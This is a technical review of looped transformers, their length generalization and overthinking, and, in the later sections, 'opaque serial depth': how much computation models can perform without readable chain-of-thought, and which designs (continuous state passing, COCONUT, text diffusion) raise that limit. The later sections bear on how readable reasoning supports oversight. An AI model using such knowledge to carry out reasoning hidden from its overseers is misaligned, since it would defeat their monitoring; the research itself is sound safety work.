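In the cycle task, the prompt contains every arrow, but a language model often has to recall facts from its weights. This gives looping another possible advantage. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". A network first has to recall that John Lennon is the performer, and then that Yoko Ono is his spouse. If an untied network stores the fact about Lennon's spouse only in its early layers, those layers have already run by the time it has identified Lennon. A looped network runs the same layers again, so it can still retrieve that fact.

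They tested this with 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. Each network trained on all the individual facts and on 273,600 two-hop questions. Those questions used only 95% of the facts, so the other 5% appeared in training only as individual facts. One test used new two-hop questions that combined facts from the 95%, and a harder test used questions that combined facts from the other 5%.

A four-layer network without looping failed the harder test completely. The same four layers passed it when looped, after about 7,000 epochs with two loops and about 2,000 with four. An eight-layer network without weight sharing between layers, which has the same effective depth as four layers looped twice, never scored above zero however long it trained.

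The network with four loops learned in three stages. It fitted the training questions after about 100 passes, and much later began to answer new questions about familiar combinations of facts. It began to combine the held-out facts only after it was nearly perfect on those questions.

Kohli and colleagues then looked at which layer of the untied eight-layer network recalled the first fact. For facts the network had practiced combining, the linking entity (Lennon, in the example) appeared by about layer 5. For the held-out facts it appeared only from layer 7, too late for a second lookup. Training had never required the network to recall those facts earlier, because a question about a single fact needs an answer only after the last layer. So an untied network may recall the first fact too late, as well as storing the second too early, and looping helps with both problems.

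### Longer chains and too many loops

In a second experiment, Kohli and colleagues trained networks on longer chains of facts about 200 entities. They added each new length only after the network had reached 95% accuracy on the previous one, and ended training when it could not. More loops in training allowed longer chains, and extra loops at test time extended the range further:

| Loops in training | Longest chain learned in training | Longest chain with extra loops at test time |
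|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 hops | 17 hops |
| 8 | 16 hops | 24 hops |

Without extra loops, all the networks performed poorly on chains longer than those in training. Part of the difference between the two rows comes from the training data, because the network with eight loops also trained on longer chains. When both networks trained on chains of up to 12 hops, they reached 14 and 19 hops. Networks trained with four or fewer loops did not improve with extra loops.

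A network trained with a random number of loops for each batch, between two and eight, learned longer chains than networks trained with any fixed number. It needed over 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four hops, but then quickly learned chains of up to 19. Discovering the step to repeat was apparently much harder than repeating it, as in the star-graph experiments with larger language models.

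Too many loops made the answers worse. The gap between the scores of the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer grew at first, then shrank with more loops. The gap's peak was lower for longer chains, so extra loops helped those less. Training with a random number of loops slowed the decline. Stopping once the output had settled and the network's confidence was high also helped, because easy questions then used fewer loops.

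Untied networks with 8, 16 and 24 layers learned shorter chains than looped networks of the same effective depth, and they never handled chains longer than those they were trained on.

An earlier version of this experiment seemed far more successful, with networks trained on up to 40 hops still working at 80. But when the researchers swapped internal vectors during a 60-hop question, they found that the answer depended mainly on the last few relations. Different starting entities probably led to the same entity after enough hops, so the networks could ignore most of the chain. The final version prevents this by making every relation one-to-one.

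### Looped language models

In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) first compared looped and untied networks on small tasks. A single layer looped 12 times added 32 three-digit numbers with 99.6% accuracy, while 12 separate layers reached 100%. On 32-hop lookups, one layer looped six times scored 99.5% and six separate layers scored 99.6%. Methods like pointer doubling can follow 32 hops in that few rounds. On these tasks, looping reduced the number of parameters but didn't solve anything the untied networks missed.

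They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of text. The largest had 24 layers and a billion parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The other columns give accuracy in percent.

| Model | Perplexity | Facts from memory | Questions about a given text | Math word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
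| 12 layers, two loops | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 12 layers | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 4 layers, six loops | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 4 layers | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |

The looped models were worse than the 24-layer model at predicting text and recalling facts, but better at the simple reasoning tasks. The four-layer looped model had only a sixth as many layers of weights as the 24-layer model. On math, eight layers looped three times scored slightly below the 24-layer model, and six layers looped four times scored slightly above it.

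The simple reasoning tasks involve very short chains. A typical prompt sets a = 1, b = 2, c = a and d = b, and asks for d. The gains on these tasks are therefore weak evidence that looped language models carry out long iterative procedures.

Larger looped models seem to perform well for their size. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the Ouro models on 7.7 trillion tokens with four loops. The 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model scored 82.4% on the math test MATH500, compared with 59.6% for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model with almost three times as many parameters. The Ouro model scored lower than Qwen3-4B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (67.4% against 73.2%).

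This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looping, because the two models also differ in training data, size and computation. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Loop the Loopies!* that training with four loops takes about four times as much computation, so the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro model should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters.

### What is an extra loop worth?

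Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 language models to measure this. The models had an effective depth of 20 layers and used one, two, four or eight loops. At equal width, they needed about the same computation per token, but those with more loops had fewer distinct layers. The loss followed an effective parameter count:

*N*ₑ = *N*₁ + *r*^0.46 × *N*₂

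where *N*₁ is the number of parameters outside the looped block, *N*₂ is the number inside it, and *r* is the number of loops. If looping were as good as adding new layers, the exponent would be 1. If it did nothing, the exponent would be 0. Four loops are worth 4^0.46, or about 1.9 blocks with separate weights. For example, a looped model with 410 million parameters performed like an untied one with 580 million, but cost as much to train as one with a billion.

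The exponent depends on the design. It rose to 0.65 when the researchers let two parallel streams of information pass between loops, and fell to 0.38 when they backpropagated through only the later loops. They found no consistent difference between looped and untied models on math problems or simple reasoning tasks, and so did not reproduce the reasoning advantage that Saunshi and colleagues had reported. They trained their models with less computation, perhaps too little for the difference to show.

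An extra loop may have looked not worth adding because these models gave up parameters to make room for it. *SMELT*, a study from August 2026, avoids this with mixture-of-experts models. Each layer in these models contains many small feedforward networks, or experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, so adding experts adds parameters with almost no extra computation. The study looped the middle half of the layers twice, made the model narrower to offset the added computation, and added experts to restore the parameter count. It also kept the memory for stored keys and values about the same.

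With all three budgets nearly equal, the looped models reached the same loss with 6.8% to 18% less training computation. The advantage held for models with up to 54 billion parameters. Two loops worked better than three or four, because each extra loop required a narrower model. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so small differences between loop counts may be noise.

Gao and colleagues also found that two loops worked best. Their looped 20-billion-parameter model overtook an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model on an average of eight tests after about 600 billion training tokens, and was ahead at 800 billion. They matched the two models by training time, but the looped model did about 42% more computation, by a rough count, because it needed less memory and so ran more efficiently.

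Looping can therefore improve language models even on a fixed budget, but the best designs use only two loops. Networks with two loops never solved the cycle task, and longer chains of facts also required more loops, so these language models may benefit from something other than learning an iterative algorithm.

### Three possible explanations

Looping narrows the set of functions the network can learn, because the network can't learn a separate method for each stage of the problem. Looping may also make a good solution easier to reach, and it lets the network use stored knowledge more than once.

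Saunshi and colleagues tested whether encouraging layers to be similar is enough without tying their weights. They trained an untied 24-layer model with a penalty that pushed each block of four layers to have weights similar to the next block's. Perplexity barely changed, from 7.40 to 7.38, but accuracy rose from 29.3% to 36.4% on math problems and from 47.5% to 57.2% on the simple reasoning tasks. The model could still express different functions in different layers, so the benefit came from steering training toward repeated computation. A weaker penalty slightly improved accuracy on math but lowered it on the simple reasoning tasks.

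Models that grow during training provide similar evidence. They start with few layers and gain more by copying existing ones, and the copies can then change. Saunshi and colleagues report that this also improved reasoning at a given perplexity, and *From Growing to Looping* (2026) studies how far grown and looped models share a bias toward reasoning. Starting with repeated layers may therefore be enough to produce this bias, even if their weights later become different.

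Looping can also strengthen the training signal. If a network performs each step correctly with probability *p*, as in the earlier example with five permutations, its accuracy on eight hops of the 16-node cycle is 1/16 + (15/16)*p*⁸. When each hop has its own weights, improving one hop raises accuracy at the rate (15/16)*p*⁷. When all eight hops share weights, the rate is eight times higher because one change improves every hop. But when *p* is 0.1, even this higher rate is less than one in a million, so looping doesn't remove the flat loss at the start of training. This may be why both small studies introduced long chains gradually.

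*SMELT* suggests that sharing a layer also helps because the layer receives gradients from its last use, which is closer to the output. This resembles the effect of the extra outputs that helped some of the untied runs succeed on the cycle task.

Sharing weights can also make training harder. *DeepLoop* (2026) points out that each change to a shared layer applies in every loop, so its effects accumulate. Zhu and colleagues began training Ouro with eight loops but switched to four because of sudden jumps in the loss. They also needed lower learning rates than for ordinary models with the same number of parameters. On the cycle task, however, the looped network tolerated higher learning rates than an untied one of the same effective depth.

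Initialization may explain part of that result. Sesodia and colleagues set the output weights of each attention and feedforward step to zero at the start, so that every loop initially left the vectors unchanged, but they did this only in the looped networks. This may matter a great deal, because when Kohli and colleagues replaced the zero initialization with the usual random one, more loops no longer brought consistent gains, and five runs of the same network behaved very differently. Sesodia and colleagues' looped networks also received a learned signal that identified the current loop, but three of four runs still succeeded without it.

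Reusing stored knowledge is the best explanation for the two-hop results, but it can't explain the cycle results, since the prompt there contains all the arrows. In the two-hop task, the untied network had learned to combine familiar facts, so training had found a working method. The network failed only on facts that were available in the wrong layers. It could store each fact in both its early and late layers, but this would use up capacity. Zhu and colleagues found that looped and ordinary models both store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, and that looped models are much better at combining what they have stored.

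This explanation fits some designs better than others. Gao and colleagues run each layer twice in a row before moving to the next, so their model can't return to an early layer after a later one has found the linking fact. In their tests, this order still eventually did better than looping the whole stack.

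## How far does a learned loop work beyond its training depth?

A looped transformer can run its block more times after training than during it, because extra loops need no new weights. If the block has learned one step of an algorithm, more loops should let the model solve longer problems. In experiments, extra loops often help, but too many can turn correct answers into wrong ones.

### Early experiments

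*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea on looped convolutional networks, in which each position combines information from its neighbors. One task was to report, at every position in a string, the parity of all the bits so far. Networks trained on 32-bit strings solved 25% to 35% of 40-bit strings when they ran for the same 9 to 11 iterations as in training, and over 90% when they ran for more. Networks trained on 9×9 mazes with 20 iterations solved about half of 13×13 mazes at 20 iterations and over 70% at 25.

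Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, found that recurrent networks deteriorate when they run for far more iterations than in training, a problem they named overthinking. To prevent it, they gave the network the original problem again in every iteration, so that the information couldn't be lost along the way. They also started part of the training from a partial solution, which the network produced by running for a random number of iterations, and trained it to finish from there. This discourages the network from learning a procedure that works only at a specific iteration, such as the fifth. After training on 32-bit strings and 9×9 mazes, these networks could handle 512-bit strings and 201×201 mazes.

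Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, applied the idea to transformers. They used more loops for longer inputs and gave a label only for the final output. Because training mixed many lengths, the same block had to finish after nine loops on some inputs and after ten on others, which encouraged it to learn a repeatable step. Networks trained to compute the parity of up to 20 bits were nearly perfect on more than 40 bits. On addition and copying, the looped networks still worked on inputs ten symbols longer than any in training, where ordinary transformers failed.

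This scheme requires knowing how many steps each training problem takes. At test time, the network can run up to a maximum number of loops and return the output with the highest confidence. That worked well on addition and copying, where the output stayed the same for several loops once it was right. On parity, the output kept changing, and picking the loop count separately for each input was less reliable.

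### A window of useful loop counts

Yang and colleagues worked out mathematically why too many loops cause errors in graph connectivity. Their network is a single attention layer that runs *K* times in training and *T* times in testing. As in the networks of Ye and colleagues, the input is a matrix, *P*, with one row per vertex. Each vertex keeps at least half its weight and splits the rest equally among its neighbors. An inner vertex of a path, for example, keeps half and passes a quarter to each neighbor.

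Multiplying *P* by itself repeats this spreading until each vertex's weight is distributed evenly across its component, the part of the graph it can reach. The training target is this final state, which is 1/*s* for two vertices in the same component of *s* vertices and zero for two vertices in different components. Each loop triples the number of spreading steps, so *T* loops perform 3ᵀ steps.

If training treats all vertices alike and starts from suitable weights, only one number in the trained weights affects the output. Yang and colleagues call it γ. After *T* loops, the network's score for vertices *i* and *j* is

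*w* × (entry *i*, *j* of *P* to the power 3ᵀ) + (1 − *w*)/*N*

where *N* is the number of vertices and *w* = γ^((3ᵀ − 1)/2). The part multiplied by *w* depends on the graph. The rest is the same for every pair, connected or not.

Training has to choose *w* at *K* loops. The loss there is

½ [κ(1 − *w*)² + δ*w*²]

Here κ is the average number of components in a training graph, minus one. δ is the average squared error, summed over all pairs, that remains if the network spreads perfectly for 3ᴷ steps and stops. A lower *w* reduces the error from unfinished spreading, but it also blurs the difference between components. The best compromise is *w* = κ/(κ + δ), which means

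γ = (1 + δ/κ)^(−2/(3ᴷ − 1))

Yang and colleagues prove that training converges to this value. Some pairs are too far apart for the network to finish linking, and training compensates for them with something that ignores the paths, as edge counting does in the networks of Ye and colleagues.

The compromise does little harm at the training depth, but more loops magnify it. Each loop cubes *w* and multiplies the result by γ. Suppose that *K* = 3 and δ/κ = 0.1, so that γ is about 0.993:

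| Test loops | Spreading steps | Weight of the graph-dependent part |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 81 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 243 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 729 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 0.0003 |

By seven loops, the network gives nearly the same score to every pair of vertices. In the experiments, a pair counted as connected if its score was more than half the geometric mean of the two vertices' scores with themselves, so the network classified every pair as connected.

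The last safe loop depends on both the weight and the number of components. When a graph has *c* components of equal size and the spreading is complete, this rule creates false connections once *w* falls below 1/(1 + *c*). With two components the limit is 1/3, so the fifth loop is the last safe one in the table. With 16 components the limit is about 0.06, and six loops are still safe.

Too few loops cause the opposite error, because weight from one end of a long path hasn't reached the other. Yang and colleagues trained a network with three loops on graphs of eight 4-vertex paths. With six loops, it labeled every pair correctly in a graph of two 16-vertex paths. Their formulas make every loop count from five to ten correct, because δ/κ is about 0.0002 for these training graphs, although they write that fewer or more than six loops fail. With four loops, the network misses connections between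 distant vertices, and with 11 it joins the two paths.

### How many loops to train with

More training loops leave less unfinished spreading, which lowers δ and brings γ closer to 1. The effect on the range is large. Yang and colleagues trained networks on 13-vertex paths in graphs of 8,192 vertices, then tested them on longer paths:

| Training loops | Longest paths solved |
|---|---|
| 3 | 18 vertices |
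| 4 | 56 vertices |
| 5 | 1,000 vertices |
| 6 | At least 4,096 vertices, the longest tested |

The table uses the best test loop count for each network, chosen after seeing the results, so it shows what was possible rather than what a user would get. But a single loop count, chosen from the training data alone, can provably be enough for much harder graphs. If the number of training loops grows as fast as the training paths require, the network can solve paths of nearly the square of the training length, in the limit of long paths.

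Training on harder graphs can shorten the range over which a learned loop works. With five training loops, networks trained on 13-vertex paths solved paths of up to 1,000 vertices, while those trained on 34-vertex paths managed at most 56. Networks trained on 93-vertex paths managed at most 32, so they failed even at their training length. Five loops left too much of the spreading unfinished on those paths, and training compensated by lowering γ.

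Training with many loops can stop the network from learning. If γ starts at 0.96, the graph-dependent part has a weight of 0.59 after three loops but less than one in a million after six, so the training signal almost disappears. In one experiment, networks with up to four training loops reached the best solution, while those with six or eight barely improved at any learning rate tested. In another experiment with ten times more computation, networks with six loops caught up, but those with eight still did not. Starting γ at 0.999 solved the problem, though such a network can already handle fairly hard graphs before any training.

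The theory assumes attention without softmax, no feedforward step, and training on the whole distribution of graphs rather than a sample. Overthinking in other networks may have different causes. For instance, the networks of Kohli and colleagues also got worse with excess loops, but they had to recall facts from their weights, which the theory doesn't cover.

### What the network repeats

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, studied what small looped transformers repeat internally on longer problems. They compared two existing designs. One follows Fan and colleagues, who match the number of loops to the input length and supply the input again in every loop. The other follows Kohli and colleagues, who vary the number of loops independently of the length and supply the input only once. The designs also differ in other details, so the comparison can't show which difference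 causes a result.

In the main task, the prompt gives a starting entity and a list of relations. The network has to follow the relations one at a time, using facts stored in its weights, and name the last entity. Training inputs had at most 12 tokens, one for the starting entity and up to 11 for relations. Both designs also worked on longer inputs, but in different ways.

The matched design keeps the current entity at the position where the network will give its answer. In each loop, that position attends to the next relation and applies it. On inputs of length 15, the researchers could read the correct entity there after every hop. When they replaced the vector at that position with one from another example, the network applied the next relation from the original input to the other example's entity.

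The network also marks which relations it has already used. Liang and colleagues found a direction in its vectors that separates these from the relations still to come. At position 14 of length-20 inputs, replacing a relation's vector with its "used" version cut accuracy on that hop to 9.4%. Adding the direction back restored accuracy to 93.8%, while adding a random direction of the same size had no effect.

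The other design stores each entity at the position of the relation that led to it, so results move along the sequence by one or two positions per loop. When the researchers replaced the fifth entity in 14-hop questions with one from a chain with a different start, the network gave the answer that followed from the new entity in 73% of cases. Replacing the twelfth entity, which lies beyond the training range, changed the thirteenth to match in 56% of cases.

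These swaps are better evidence of a reusable step than those Sesodia and colleagues made on the cycle task, which rarely had the expected effect. They also show that storing the right entity isn't enough. After a few more loops, an entity's vector still identified it 96.9% of the time, but the network could hardly use that vector for the next hop, and the score for the correct next entity fell from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a single direction that separates fresh vectors from old ones raised the score to 0.698.

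### Why both designs fail on very long chains

In the matched design, longer prompts damage the vector that holds the current entity, even at hops the network handles well in shorter prompts. On inputs of length 30, accuracy on hops 12 to 19 was 5.5%. Swapping in the vector from the same loop of a matching length-20 input raised it to 83.6%. The mark that separates used relations from unused ones also weakens, from about 28 at position 15 to 9 at position 23. In the other design, the network's confidence in the correct entity fell from 0.98 at hop 5 to 0.71 at hop 16 of a 29-hop chain.

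Neither design reliably recovers from an error. The matched design overwrites the previous entity and so cannot return to it, while the other design keeps earlier entities in a form it can no longer use. If each hop has a 2% chance of error and nothing repairs the errors, a 30-hop chain has a 55% chance of being error-free and a 100-hop chain has a 13% chance. The measured decline would be steeper, because later hops are less reliable than early ones.

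### Right answers without the intermediate states

Liang and colleagues also found networks that worked on longer inputs even though most intermediate states were hard to read from the networks' vectors. In one task, the network starts with a number, then repeatedly multiplies by the next number in the prompt, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed modulus. With a modulus of 50, the matched design worked on longer inputs, but the running value became clear mainly near the end.

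The task makes this possible. If the next multiplier is 10, then 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so the rest of the calculation doesn't depend on which of them the network had. If the multiplier after that is 5, the result is 6 whatever the earlier value was. A network can therefore skip much of the calculation and still answer correctly, as in the first version of Kohli and colleagues' experiment with 40-hop chains.

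When the modulus is prime, multiplying different values by the same number gives different results, unless that number is a multiple of the modulus. The matched design generalized for all five composite moduli tested, but for only one of the three primes, 11. For 11, and in the task with entities and relations, the intermediate states were much easier to read. So correct answers on long inputs are good evidence of an iterative algorithm only if the answer depends on the earlier steps.

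### Running a language model for more loops

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers process the input, four layers loop, and two more produce the output, so 32 loops give an effective depth of 132 layers. Each loop also receives the processed input, as Bansal and colleagues had recommended. An earlier training run failed because the model learned to ignore the result of the previous loop, so it predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one.

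The final model did use its loops. When it wrote out its steps on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it solved none with a single loop and 35% to 42% with 32 loops, depending on how strictly the researchers matched answers. How many loops helped depended on the prompt. On a set of science questions, accuracy stopped improving after eight to 12 loops when the prompt contained no examples, but kept improving until about 32 loops when it contained 25 to 50.

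*Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested the same model on GSM8K at four loop counts:

| Loops | Effective depth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36 | 26.7% |
| 16 | 68 | 38.2% |
| 32 | 132 | 39.1% |
| 64 | 260 | 39.7% |

Going from 16 loops to 64 added 1.5 percentage points, while each doubling roughly halved the speed. These results also don't show that the loop works beyond its training depth. Le and colleagues caution that a gain from more loops counts as extrapolation only if the model was never trained with that many. Huginn was trained with a random number of loops that averaged 32, and the distribution Geiping and colleagues describe exceeds 64 about one time in 20.

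The loops don't seem to replace written steps. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, told Huginn to give only the final answer. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 3.1% with four loops to 4.9% with 32, and was still below 5% with 256.

Lu and colleagues also looked for intermediate results in simple sums such as 2 × 3 + 1. If the model worked step by step, the 6 should rank high among its candidate tokens before the 7 does. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few loops, and the 7 generally ranked higher. Around the sixth loop, the order briefly reversed in most examples. The model might have been checking its answer against the intermediate result, but they did not test this.

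This is weak evidence against step-by-step reasoning in Huginn. The analysis covered only 67 problems because the researchers needed correct answers with single-digit results, and the model solved just 19% of the full set. The readings also depended heavily on the method and the layer. At the end of each loop, one method found words like "friendships" where another found digits. Lu and colleagues accept that their probes could have missed subtler reasoning, and suggest swapping internal vectors as a better test. Liang and colleagues have since done this in small networks and found that an entity could be easy to read but useless for the next step.

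Newer training methods may make extra loops more useful. Gao and colleagues list several from 2026, including random stopping, which improves results at loop counts not used in training, and training for stability, which reduces drift as loops are added.

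## How many steps can language models take without writing them down?

Even with extra loops, Huginn could hardly solve school math problems without writing out its steps. The best models of 2026 do far better. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, solves 77% of a set of competition math problems without writing out its steps. A model's architecture limits how long a chain of computation it can complete between written tokens, and researchers have estimated this limit for several models. In tests, though, models manage only a handful of dependent steps, far fewer than the limit seems to allow.

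### Measuring the ceiling

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation in a model that doesn't pass through a step people can read. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Jonah Brown-Cohen, David Lindner and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind measure it in gates, because what counts as a layer is often unclear. Each gate either combines two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function such as ReLU to one number. The depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The number of gates in the circuit may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters, since otherwise a huge lookup table could replace a deep network.

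Finding the shallowest circuit is probably intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. The simplest choice is to follow the network's own arithmetic. Take a small feedforward network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

| Part of the network | Operations in a row | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply by a weight (1), apply ReLU (1) | 2 |
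| Second hidden layer | Multiply by weights (1), add four numbers (2), apply ReLU (1) | 4 |
| Output | Multiply by weights (1), add four numbers (2) | 3 |

The total is 9. Each gate has at most two inputs, so adding four numbers takes two levels. The first level adds two pairs, and the second adds the two sums. Adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* levels, rounded up, so adding 4,000 numbers takes 12 levels.

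In a language model that reasons in text, the count starts again at every token, because people can read the tokens. However much the model writes, its opaque serial depth is only that of its deepest single forward pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text:

| Model | Upper bound | At the maximum text length |
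|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 |

The length of the text has little effect on the bound. In the smallest model, only four of the 26 layers attend to the whole text, and each of them adds 2 log₂ *T* levels for a text of length *T*. Doubling the length adds only 8 levels to a total of more than 4,000. The researchers also wrote a program that calculates a bound from a model's code in a few seconds. Its bounds were about 28% higher than the researchers' own because it misses some ways to simplify the circuit.

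### Which steps count as readable?

The count depends on which steps one accepts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what a step contains, or whether training pushed the step to resemble human writing. Nathan Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, set a more definite standard in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They accept a step as readable only if:

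1. pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable output there, such as text, code or images;
2. the developers have not added outputs that lack such a meaning;
3. the developers have not changed the model so that it treats the output as some other kind of data.

The second condition excludes models that reason in invented tokens or continuous vectors. The third excludes a model that translates its internal vectors into text and back, because the text would just be a code for the vectors.

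Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change the count, even if it garbles the written reasoning. A low count therefore doesn't guarantee that people can follow the reasoning. But the rule lets developers work out the count before they train a model.

Sheffield and colleagues also repeat the count with more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit values. One such gate can multiply two inputs by fixed weights, add the results and apply ReLU, which takes three levels in the original count. These gates lower their bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model from 4,490 to 1,954, so figures from the two counts aren't comparable.

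For a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of *d* numbers and a text of *S* tokens, their count is roughly

*L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

GPT-3 has 96 layers, vectors of 12,288 numbers and a maximum text length of 2,048 tokens. If every layer attends to the whole text, the count is 96 × (56 + 11 + 17) = 8,064 steps. Doubling the number of layers would double the count, while doubling the vector length would add only 384 steps.

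In open-weight models, serial depth has grown slowly, roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses for each token. Sheffield and colleagues combine this with two other trends: training computation has grown about fivefold a year, and the best number of parameters grows as the square root of training computation. Serial depth would then grow by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, each year and double every three to four years. No open-weight model that reasons in text has a serial depth above 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

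Some models have more depth than their number of layers suggests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs two normalization routines in each of its 61 layers, and each routine adds 100 levels, for a total of 12,200. These routines handle only 16 numbers each and have no learned weights, so they can't do any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues regard counting these levels as a flaw in their measure. They take the extra depth of Kimi-K3 more seriously, because its layers carry a learned state along the text.

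### Designs that raise the ceiling

In a full-bandwidth transformer, a design from August 2026, each forward pass sends the next one a continuous internal state as well as the written token. People can still read the text, but the computation can continue from pass to pass without appearing in it. The longest chain of unwritten steps is therefore roughly the depth of one pass times the number of tokens. At 1,954 levels per pass, as in the smallest Gemma 3 model, 1,000 tokens would allow about two million steps.

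COCONUT, a method from Meta, has a similar effect because the model feeds its last internal vector back in as the next input, in place of a token. Looping raises the limit less, because the chain of unwritten steps still ends at the next written token. Looping a whole network eight times multiplies the number of steps in that chain by eight, however many tokens the model then writes.

For DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model from Google, the count depends almost entirely on what one accepts as readable. The model starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the tokens it considers likely. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, compared it with the ordinary Gemma 4 model on which it is based:

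| Model | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read what passes between revisions | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they can't | 608,016 |

The highest figure assumes all 48 revisions. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce it to about a third.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the vectors are readable by removing everything from them except the most likely tokens. The model's scores on coding, math and science tests did not fall when they kept only the top eight tokens at each position, or only those with a probability above 3%. With the 3% cutoff, most of the remaining tokens matched or resembled the final text at that position or nearby. This is good evidence for the lower figure. DiffusionGemma still has high depth under the rule of Sheffield and colleagues, because that rule depends on how a model passes information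 along, not on the results of such tests.

All these figures are upper bounds on circuit depth, not counts of reasoning steps. Many of the levels just add up numbers in matrix products. The bounds can also be a poor guide when comparing models. The same program gives a bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B but only 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B. The smaller model uses a mixture of experts, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues had expected to reduce depth. The program follows the calculation as the programmers wrote it, so part of the gap may come from the code and not from what the models can compute.

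### Combining facts from memory

"Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" is a two-hop question, because the model has to recall the year and then the country. Two lookups should fit easily within the depth of any large model, but researchers have found it surprisingly hard to teach models to do both without writing down the first result.

Yao and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch need more layers and far more data for each extra hop. In 2024, Boshi Wang and colleagues found that small transformers learned to combine stored facts only after training far beyond the point where they fit the training data. Even then, the networks could not combine facts that they had not been trained to combine.

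Early results on pretrained models, reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), were also poor. In 2023, Press and colleagues described a "compositionality gap", in which models failed two-hop questions even when they could answer each part separately. In 2024, Biran and colleagues looked inside models and found that they often retrieved the linking entity but didn't use it in the higher layers. The entity may appear too late for the second lookup, as in the untied networks of Kohli and colleagues.

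A model can also answer correctly without taking every step. "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often occur in the same text, so a model might give the right country without retrieving the year. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

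Inventing the facts rules out this shortcut. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with one learned in pretraining. This success is strong evidence of real two-hop reasoning, but the failure is harder to interpret because models may store facts from fine-tuning differently from facts that appeared in many contexts.

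In ordinary pretraining, models seem to learn late how to take multiple steps without writing them down. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had to give a person's year of birth. When this took one step, every model scored at least 99.1%. When they had to go through another person first, most models did little better than guessing. Only transformers with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

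### Two, three and four hops in large models

Larger models can combine familiar facts. Ryan Greenblatt tested this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, where "no-CoT" means without a chain of thought. A typical question is who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. The model has to recall that the number is 43 and then who won in 1943. A three-hop question might also require the winner's day of birth.

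Greenblatt chose links that are unlikely to occur in ordinary text, and spread the answers so that always guessing the most common one would score below 5%. He also avoided phrases that practically name the linking entity. For example, "the 17th US president" is so closely tied to Andrew Johnson that asking for the 17th US president's birthday takes little more than one hop.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
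|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did clearly better than chance on four hops. The two newer models' scores come from prompts that ended with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300. Without the filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three.

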